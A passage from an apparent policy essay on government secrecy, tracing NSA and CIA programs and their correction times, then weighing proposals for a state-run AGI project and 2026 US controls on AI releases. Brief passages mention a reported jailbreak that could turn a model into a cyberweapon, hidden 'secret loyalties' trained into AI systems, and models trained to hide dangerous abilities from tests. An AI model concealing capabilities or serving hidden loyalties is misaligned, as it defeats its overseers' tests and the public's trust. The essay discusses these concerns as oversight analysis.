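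The Justice Department considered prosecutions. Its lawyers found 23 categories of questionable surveillance by several agencies and thought eight of the categories worth discussing further, according to their March 1977 summary, published as The Intercept's *Department of Justice Prosecutive Summary into NSA and CIA Criminal Activities* (2014). Five other categories were too old to prosecute. Bamford, who obtained the file for a book, quotes the lawyers' complaint that they had to ask "the right question to elicit the right answer" and probably had not always known enough to do so. They expected suspects to pass the blame up to the president and "from the living to the dead". Nobody faced charges. In April 1981 the NSA complained to the new attorney general about the file's release (NSA, 1981), and that July the Justice Department asked Bamford to return it, but he had already sent a copy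 to London.

### Phone records, 2001 to 2015

The NSA started collecting Americans' phone records in October 2001, under the same presidential authorization as the wiretapping. The records showed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search them for links to suspected terrorists.

*USA Today* reported the collection in May 2006, but the government would not confirm it. That July, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a lawsuit over the records, citing the state secrets privilege. By then the government had found a firmer legal basis for the program. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent executive-branch agency, the surveillance court first approved it in May 2006. The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation.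 In effect, the judges agreed that practically everyone's calls were relevant, and they did not write or publish a full opinion explaining why until 2013.

In *How the Phone Dragnet Slipped Through Cracks in Oversight*, Kaufman (2014) blames the whole oversight system for how long the program lasted. Kaufman worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was suing over the program, but some members of Congress had made similar complaints. In 2011 two senators on the Intelligence Committee warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but they could not say what the interpretation was. In March 2013 one of them, Ron Wyden, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no.

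On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records every day. Clapper confirmed the program the next day. The public had first read about the program seven years earlier, but critics now had the order as evidence, and the ACLU, as a Verizon customer, could show that the order covered its own records.

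Thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to review the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, according to Free Government Information. In January 2014 the board recommended ending the program. *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection Customer Phone Records Unlawful*, by the law firm Hunton, summarizes the board's finding that the NSA had gone further than the statute allowed. The board also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

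A federal appeals court in New York ruled on May 7, 2015, that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It did not order a halt because Congress was already debating the matter. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to get narrower court orders to obtain them. The NSA stopped the bulk collection at the end of November.

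In September 2020 another appeals court, in California, also found that the program had broken the law, and thought it might have been unconstitutional. The case concerned four men convicted of sending money to a Somali militant group. Officials had cited it as proof that the phone records were useful. The judges read the classified file and wrote that it did not support this. They upheld the convictions anyway because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

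Nobody received compensation, and nobody went to prison for running the program, although prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage. Clapper later said the government would have avoided the whole problem if it had explained the program to Congress and the public from the start, as quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014).

### CIA detention and interrogation, 2002 to 2009

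The CIA held its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, from March 2002. That August, the Justice Department approved harsh interrogation methods for him, including long periods without sleep and waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. The agency eventually held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad.

The *Washington Post* described rough CIA interrogations in December 2002 and revealed in November 2005 that some of the prisons were in Eastern Europe, but the government did not admit to the program until September 2006. It did so largely because the Supreme Court had ruled that June, in a case about military trials, that the Geneva Conventions' ban on cruel treatment covered al-Qaeda prisoners. The ruling exposed CIA officers to war crimes charges. President Bush moved 14 prisoners to the military base at Guantánamo Bay and asked Congress to give the officers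 legal protection. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee first heard details of the interrogation methods on the day Bush acknowledged the program in a speech.

The program continued after the government admitted to it. The CIA last used its harsh methods in November 2007, and in March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the agency to the interrogation methods in an Army manual. President Obama banned the harsh methods and closed the CIA's prisons by executive order on January 22, 2009, two days after taking office.

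The fullest account came almost six years later. On December 9, 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a roughly 500-page summary of a report more than ten times as long. The committee's staff had found that at least 26 of the prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. They also concluded that the agency had repeatedly misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about how well the methods worked. During the investigation, CIA officers improperly searched the staff's computers, and the agency's director, John Brennan, apologized. The rest of the report is still classified.

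Because Obama had acted by executive order, a later president could have reversed the ban without Congress. After the report came out, Brennan would not say whether that might happen, and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, thought it possible, according to The Monkey Cage. In November 2015 Congress made the Army manual's limits legally binding on every agency.

Most of the compensation came from parties other than the CIA. Poland paid two of the prisoners after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2014, and two psychologists who had designed the interrogations for the CIA settled a lawsuit in 2017. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees and brought no charges. One CIA officer with a link to the program, John Kiriakou, went to prison. He had confirmed the waterboarding on television in 2007 and later pleaded guilty to giving a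 reporter the name of a covert colleague.

### Nine correction times

Correction time is the time from the start of a harmful secret practice to a binding act that ends it. The table includes the cases from earlier sections and two more CIA programs, one that opened letters between Americans and the Soviet Union and another, MKUltra, that tested drugs on people without their knowledge. Where the press reported a practice in stages, the table uses the disclosure that forced the government to respond.

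| Secret practice | Began | Main disclosure | Act that ended it | Years to disclosure | Correction time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Apr 1945 | Nov 1993 | New consent rules, Nov 1947 | 49 | 3 |
| Copying of telegrams | Aug 1945 | Jul 1975 | Defense secretary's order, May 1975 | 30 | 30 |
| Nevada fallout without proper warnings | Jan 1951 | 1979 | Test ban treaty, Oct 1963 | 28 | 13 |
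| CIA mail opening | 1952 | Dec 1974 | CIA decision, 1973 | 22 | 21 |
| MKUltra | Apr 1953 | Jun 1975 | CIA decision, 1973 | 22 | 20 |
| Hiding Chevaline's cost from Parliament | Oct 1973 | Jan 1980 | New reporting rule, 1982 | 6 | 9 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | Oct 2001 | Dec 2005 | Surveillance court orders, Jan 2007 | 4 | 5 |
| Collection of phone records | Oct 2001 | Jun 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, Jun 2015 | 12 | 14 |
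| CIA detention and interrogation | Mar 2002 | Nov 2005 | President's order, Jan 2009 | 4 | 7 |
| **Median** | | | | **22** | **13** |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. One could date the end of the CIA interrogation case to the 2015 law, or the end of the plutonium case to when the public learned of it, because the government kept hiding what it had done to the patients. Either change, or both, would raise the median to 14 years.

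In the first five cases, the practice stopped before the main disclosure. Officials ended four of these practices for their own reasons, and a treaty ended the fifth. Outsiders may have hastened the end of SHAMROCK, but they found out about the others too late to stop them. In the remaining four cases, outsiders learned of the practice before it ended, and it stopped between one and just over three years later. The legislatures, courts and newspapers of the two countries therefore acted fairly quickly once they had solid information, and most of the delay came before they had it.

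The table includes only secrets that came out. If a practice from the 1950s is still hidden, its correction time may be longer than any listed here. Correction times for recent cases are also likely to look too short, because a program that began in 2001 could appear in the table only if someone exposed it within 25 years. The shorter times since 2001 are therefore weak evidence that oversight has improved. The table could also be too pessimistic, since it would miss a bad practice that a lawyer inside an agency stopped after a week. The nine cases are not independent either. The wiretapping and the phone records came from a single authorization, and the same investigations in the mid-1970s exposed three of the CIA and NSA programs. With so few cases, the median is only a rough guide to how long correction took for some well-known American and British secrets.

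### Two nuclear accidents in 1957

A dictatorship might take much longer than 13 years to correct itself. Two accidents allow a rough comparison because they happened within two weeks of each other, both at secret plants that made plutonium for bombs.

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on Soviet maps, because the plant's town was secret. The explosion contaminated an area about the size of Wales. Soldiers moved roughly 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within ten days and about 10,000 more over the next two years, without telling them why. A regional newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights.

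On October 10, workers found a fire inside a reactor at Windscale, on England's northwest coast. They put it out the next day by flooding the reactor with water. Newspapers reported the fire that weekend, and officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms and soon extended the ban to about 200 square miles. The government paid the farmers for the milk they poured away. It never restarted that reactor or the other one of the same type at the site.

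Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's first atomic bomb, finished an inquiry into the fire within about two weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish Penney's report because he was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again and feared the report would make Britain look careless. In November he released a shorter account, which partly blamed the operators' judgment. The full report gave more detail about poor instruments and confused management. The public could not read it until January 1988, under a rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. The fire had also released polonium, an ingredient of bomb triggers, but the public did not learn of that danger until the 1980s.

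The Soviet government admitted to the Kyshtym explosion in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, had described it in a British magazine in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his story as rubbish. CIA papers released in 1977 showed that the American government had known of an accident for years without disclosing it.

British people living near the reactor learned of the danger within days, while the Soviet villagers waited more than 30 years for an explanation. This difference mattered most to parents of small children, because radioactive iodine in milk can cause thyroid cancer. The British government could hardly have kept the fire quiet, since it had to tell hundreds of farmers to throw away their milk. But the British public still waited 30 years for the full official account of what had gone wrong, and the Soviet public waited 32.

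Britain also changed its rules sooner. A 1959 law created inspectors for nuclear reactors, though it exempted the authority that ran Windscale. One accident on each side is limited evidence, especially as the Soviet one was larger and happened in a remote area closed to outsiders. Still, the British government was much more open about the immediate danger than about its own mistakes.

### Whether officials behave better when they expect exposure

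Even if exposure comes late, officials might behave better because they know it is coming. The political scientist Michael Colaresi made the most developed version of this argument in his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014). It goes roughly as follows:

1. A government in a foreign crisis needs to keep secrets from its opponent.
2. Citizens can't tell whether it is also hiding incompetence or corruption, so they hesitate to support it.
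3. If institutions can force the secrets out later, leaders have a reason not to abuse them now.
4. Citizens know this, so they trust their leaders more and are readier to provide money and soldiers.

Colaresi uses the term "retrospective oversight" for the institutions that do this: freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with the power to investigate, and a free press. If he is right, democracies with these institutions should do better in international disputes than democracies without them.

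In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested whether stronger oversight helps democracies win disputes with other countries. He used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each side a strength, *a* or *b*, and sets the first side's chance of winning at *a* / (*a* + *b*). A country twice as strong as its opponent therefore has a two in three chance of winning. Colaresi let each country's strength depend partly on its oversight institutions. He found that stronger oversight raised a democracy's chance of winning and the number of casualties it could expect to inflict on the enemy.

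These results should reassure people who fear that oversight weakens a country, but they provide little evidence about whether officials obey the law. A government could win more disputes and still open its citizens' mail. Well-run democracies might also be better at both oversight and war, without one causing the other. As far as the political scientists Bell and Machain knew in 2018, nobody had shown that democracies with strong retrospective oversight can act more secretly in the short run, as the theory assumes (*Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis*).

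The theory also doesn't match what overseers do day to day. Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's committee on the secret services, found Colaresi's book innovative but pointed out that such bodies rarely deal with foreign policy. They mostly check how the state watches its own citizens. *Implications and Innovations* (2014), the book's last chapter, adds that oversight needs time to produce results.

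The political scientist Tobias Gibson, who reviewed Colaresi's argument for The Monkey Cage, wanted Congress to examine the executive's actions as they happen. He thought Colaresi had neglected the agencies' own inspectors general. He also doubted that new oversight bodies would help, since each might leave the tedious work to the others.

The CIA's record is more direct evidence of how officials react to the prospect of exposure. The agency opened Americans' mail for 20 years, and its officials knew throughout that this was illegal. According to MuckRock's *The Justice Department refused to prosecute CIA for illegal surveillance*, they worried about the "flap potential", meaning the fuss if the public found out, and not about breaking the law. The Justice Department decided in 1976 and again in 1977 not to prosecute anyone.

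MKUltra began in 1953 as a search for ways to control human behavior. CIA officers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of the first was Frank Olson, an Army scientist, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. In 1957 the CIA's inspector general warned that the agency had to hide this kind of work from the American public as well as from enemies, because the public would think it unethical. The experiments continued. In January 1973, shortly before he left office, CIA Director Richard Helms had the program's files destroyed.

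Helms acted in time to prevent most of the reckoning. A presidential commission revealed the drug tests in June 1975, and Congress paid Olson's family $750,000 the following year. But investigators had few documents until 1977, when the CIA found about 20,000 pages, mostly financial records, in a storage center that Helms's staff had overlooked. Many of the victims could never be identified, so nobody could compensate them.

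The CIA destroyed evidence again in November 2005. Jose Rodriguez, who ran its clandestine service, ordered staff to shred 92 videotapes of interrogations, a week after the *Washington Post* had written about the secret prisons. White House lawyers had advised against it. According to an internal email, Rodriguez thought the public would react far worse to seeing the tapes than to learning they had been destroyed. When the *New York Times* revealed the destruction, it prompted the Senate committee to begin the inquiry that led to its 2014 report. Durham investigated the destruction too but charged no one, and the public has never seen the tapes.

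Secrecy can protect careers as well as programs. *Secrecy, Democracy and War* (Martin, 2016) retells the lawyer Scott Horton's example of a CIA officer known as "Frances" who kept rising through the agency despite serious blunders and a part in torture. Horton concludes that Congress and the press have failed as checks, leaving only whistleblowers.

Fear of exposure did change what some officials did. It helped to end SHAMROCK, the program in which the NSA collected international telegrams. In 1973 the CIA's top lawyer told colleagues to stop renting the New York office where the NSA copied tapes of the telegrams. The NSA adopted strict rules after the Church Committee's investigation, and L. Britt Snider, who was the CIA's inspector general when he wrote about SHAMROCK, thought the agency had been "especially scrupulous" with Americans' communications ever since. That restraint lasted about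 23 years from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, until the NSA began Bush's warrantless wiretapping.

The CIA's interrogators also expected an investigation one day and worried about the courts. They found it easier to get the Justice Department's written approval for their methods than to give them up. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that he would not prosecute anyone who had followed the department's legal advice in good faith.

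Prosecutors have occasionally won cases against senior officials. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorizing illegal break-ins at the homes of people connected to a radical group. The judge fined them, and President Reagan pardoned them the next spring.

Voters can punish a leader without proving a crime, if they find out soon enough. Colaresi's main examples are President Nixon, who resigned over the Watergate scandal, and President Reagan, whose approval ratings fell after the Iran-Contra affair. Both scandals broke while the president was in office. Reagan's administration had begun its secret arms sales to Iran only about fifteen months before a Lebanese magazine exposed them. In seven of the nine cases in the table, the president or prime minister who held office at the start was no longer in office by the main disclosure. In the other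 two, the wiretapping and the CIA interrogations, Bush was still in office but had already won his last election.

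## Proposals for a government-run AGI project and what governments do now

Supporters of a government AGI project disagree about what it would be for. Some fear that China will steal or overtake American AI, and they want a defense project with military-grade secrecy. Others object to a few rich people controlling the technology, and they want public ownership so that citizens can see and influence what happens. Both groups talk about nationalization, and critics sometimes answer them as if they wanted the same thing.

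### The Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known defense plan in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His plan is mostly a prediction. He thinks the government will take charge once officials see how powerful AI has become, whatever anyone prefers, probably by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to then move to a secure site to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

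Aschenbrenner expects AI labs and cloud providers to join the government in a venture that resembles the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the state would not have to own the companies. He admits this would leave an unusual amount in private hands, since no American company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. But the secrecy would be close to that of the Manhattan Project. Researchers would go through extreme vetting, work in rooms built to keep out spies, accept constant monitoring and give up some of their freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner thinks China would otherwise copy the models. The same rules would make it much harder for someone like Jacob Coxon or David Robinson to quit and criticize the project.

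His case for putting the government in command goes roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and whoever commands it could overthrow the government.
2. The special arrangements that AI companies made to restrain their leaders collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.)
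3. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to. The Constitution, the courts and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have prevented that for hundreds of years.
4. Only these institutions have proved that they can restrain someone with that much power, so the government should be in command.

The second step is fair. The third is true of an army whose size, budget and commanders are mostly public. When the government hid what it was doing, as it did with the telegrams and the plutonium injections, the same institutions often took decades to respond. Officers' refusal of illegal orders also matters only if a leader needs the officers. Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private AI company could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president or general in charge of The Project could do the same.

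Aschenbrenner acknowledges part of this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. That would be more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, because senators could at least question the nominees. But Senate confirmation did not stop CIA director Richard Helms from having the MKUltra files destroyed. Congress could also refuse to fund the project, and Aschenbrenner expects it to be involved because the work would cost trillions of dollars. He concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

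He thinks allied governments could provide another check. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to work together on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. But Britain gave up its veto in January 1948, after leading members of Congress learned of the agreement in 1947 and were angry about it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also proposes a national project but takes the opposite view of existing institutions, arguing that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power. It recommends new mechanisms, similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command would not ensure this, because although it stops a general from launching weapons without the president,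 the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

### The Manhattan Project or Apollo as a model

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority. The companies would stay private, so the program would be less like the Manhattan Project than the comparison suggests. The commission did not specify how much of the work should be secret or who outside the program could stop it.

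Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the choice of name still matters. They note that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion now, so the country could afford either kind of program. They prefer Apollo because it was public and civilian. Martell, a former chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, and Chessen argue that secret military development would concentrate power and make people suspicious of AI, much as the association with bombs hurt nuclear power. Such secrecy could also push China into a race to build power plants and data centers, which China is good at.

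The proposed Apollo-style program would pay for education, health care applications, energy and safety research. Most of the program would be visible to Congress and the press, as the Moon landings were, but the government would still protect expensive models from theft and test them for threats to national security.

While Apollo was run openly, the government kept other space work secret. In 1961, the year Apollo began, it also created the National Reconnaissance Office to run its spy satellites, and it did not admit that the office existed until 1992. An open AGI program could also have a secret counterpart. The secret program could start by copying the open program's model, whereas the National Reconnaissance Office had to build its own satellites.

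### Public ownership

Nationalization has appeared in Senate bills, but only as an option. The Cairo Review quotes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and describes it as early contingency planning. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with similar language in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and give Congress a list of possible ways to control superintelligence. Neither text specifies who would run a nationalized lab or how much of its work would be secret.

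Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on June 2, 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans votes, seats on company boards and dividends. The fund's directors could ask questions that the public cannot ask now. But directors without a security clearance could not read about a company's classified contracts, even though they would vote half its shares.

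President Trump has instead discussed voluntary stakes, which would probably be much smaller. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake like that would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow and make it a less independent check on them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was on nuclear power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government ownership because he thinks it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already happening.

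Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decided that the companies could not make enough money. They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the part that runs the data centers would become a regulated public utility, perhaps with local or regional owners. The laboratory would make its models open, train them only on properly licensed data, and aim to make them useful rather than to replace people with AGI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

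This proposal is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan, since the government would own everything and hide very little. But a national laboratory need not be open. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, still designs nuclear weapons in secret.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who reported on the Snowden leaks for the *Guardian*, wants the government to seize AI companies without compensating their owners. He made the case in a column for the news site Zeteo on October 30, 2026, and reposted it with an introduction as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He is also alarmed that the industry is becoming part of the security state and complains that the public cannot see into the labs.

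He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. But the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes. The owners would certainly sue, so a court would have an early chance to stop the takeover. If the seizure succeeded, the companies would belong to the executive branch, which also runs the security state that worries Ackerman. Citizens would see more of the labs only if the law that took them over also required them to be open.

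### The case against a single state project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, compare one Western AGI project with several. They call the answer very unclear in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power in three ways:

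- It would remove rival developers, who have the technical skill to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it.
- It would have less need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI than the project's leaders.
- It would be closer to the US government than any one of several companies could be, which would leave fewer independent centers of power.

Hadshar and Davidson also worry about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI system serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Fewer outsiders could detect these loyalties if only one project had such advanced systems.

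A single project could have rules against all this. The government could let many companies sell access to its models, for example, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. But the people in charge could abandon such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever its managers would prefer. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a good enough plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

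They acknowledge that a single project might reduce reckless competition between Western companies and better protect its models from theft. But they think regulation could limit the competition anyway. They also expect that China would respond to a single American project by speeding up and trying harder to steal from it. This prediction about China is a guess, and much of their conclusion depends on it.

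In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to the government owning AI companies, whether fully or through small stakes. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition between companies, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing the winners. He also fears for free speech. He would rather tax companies broadly and regulate them under general rules. His argument applies at least as much to an open national laboratory as to a secret one. Keeping the companies private would not guarantee openness either. Lockheed, for example, is a private company that developed stealth aircraft in secret.

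In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one or more AGI companies whose shares people everywhere could buy. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host country, probably the United States, could block a dangerous product or stop the development of more advanced models. It would promise not to nationalize the companies, which could put data centers in several countries to make seizure harder.

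Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the world's existing share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal than the American project.

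Both numbers indicate extreme inequality, but they measure ownership of the project, not the power to stop it. A poor person harmed by the company might own no shares, while an American citizen has a vote regardless of wealth. Bostrom replies that American citizens might not control a state project in practice, citing how little Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. His own model has a similar weakness, since a government that promised to leave the company alone could break its promise.

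### How the proposals score

The table shows which of the four features of a closed regime each plan would have, assuming the plan works as its supporters intend. "Likely" means the project would probably have the feature, and "open" means the plan does not settle whether it would.

| Proposal | Who would own it | Victims don't know of the harm or its cause | No outsider can compel disclosure | No outsider can order a halt | No later reckoning |
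|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Companies and the state together | Likely | Open | Likely | Open |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Open | Likely | Open | Open | Open |
| The China commission's program | Private contractors | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Apollo-style program | Open | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Nationalization as an option in Senate bills | The state, if it used the option | Open | Open | Open | Open |
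| Bernie Sanders's public fund | The public and private investors, half each | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Open national laboratories | The state | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Seizure without payment | The state | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The Project most resembles a closed regime, although its companies would stay partly private. Congress could cut off its funding, but most members would know too little about the work to use that power. Senate confirmation might give them some power to demand answers. The last column is open for The Project because, as Hadshar and Davidson fear, its leaders could have a weapon strong enough to protect them from elections and courts.

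The open national laboratories get the same scores as Bostrom's company, even though the state would own the laboratories outright and have no stake in the company. Critics of state ownership therefore need a separate argument against an open public laboratory. But supporters of such a laboratory should worry that its work could be classified later. The classification rules now exclude most of the companies' research. If the state bought the labs, a later president could classify their work without asking Congress, unless the law that created them forbade it.

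### The order that took two models offline

American officials already control some AI releases without owning an AI company. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials would use classified tests to decide which models qualified, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

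Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before. It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

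The government did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, worked out the likely one:

1. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it.
2. The Commerce Department can write to a company and tell it that it now needs a license for a particular export.
3. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs.

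The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but saw a large gap in it, because using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. If Sacks was right, the episode supports Hadshar and Davidson's point about rivals, because Amazon sells its own AI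 models and had the skill to notice the problem. But Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, and no outsider could check either account.

Anthropic would have had a hard time in court because the export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules for judicial review, although a company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a license, ending the restrictions after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with new safeguards. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said government testers had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

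Millions of users lost access and Anthropic protested the same day, so the public knew about the order. But the government gave no public evidence, and the department ended the restrictions because it changed its mind, not because a court or Congress intervened.

On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress recounts that Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. When Trump signed the June 2 order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the voluntary program would amount to licensing, and on June 26 the writer concluded that this had happened. Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can also apply pressure as a customer, by buying only from companies that take part.

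This is soft nationalization in practice. The companies kept their shareholders and profits, while officials helped decide when the companies could release their main products and to whom.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the detailed rules for its reviews around August 1 and kept them secret. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large AI companies have read the rules, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

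Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law allowed the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-September, the group narrowed its request to a few kinds of document.

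On October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The office had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and it had to list them. The list, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes, is now the best public evidence of what the government is doing:

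- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The office withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- A draft executive order from May covers the legal authority for the reviews. The office withheld it as confidential advice to the president.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that name "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The office withheld these partly to protect confidential business information.

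Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests for hacking ability, developers could train a model to hide that ability, and criminals might learn something useful. But as Tech Policy Press suggests, officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough threshold, so developers would know whether the rules applied to them. The government seems to have less reason to keep its explanation of its own legal powers secret, because it is harder to see how an enemy could use it.

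Groups harmed by being left off the list of partners might not know it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, the Democrats might never find out, because they would not see a government message to an AI company about somebody else.

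Protect Democracy's lawsuit at least forced the government to reveal how many records it had and why it was withholding them. By early November, no court had ruled on those reasons. Several senators had also asked the administration for details.

### A school strike and a request to cryptographers

The public also knows little about how the American military used AI in the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials told reporters that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

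Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the children's deaths.

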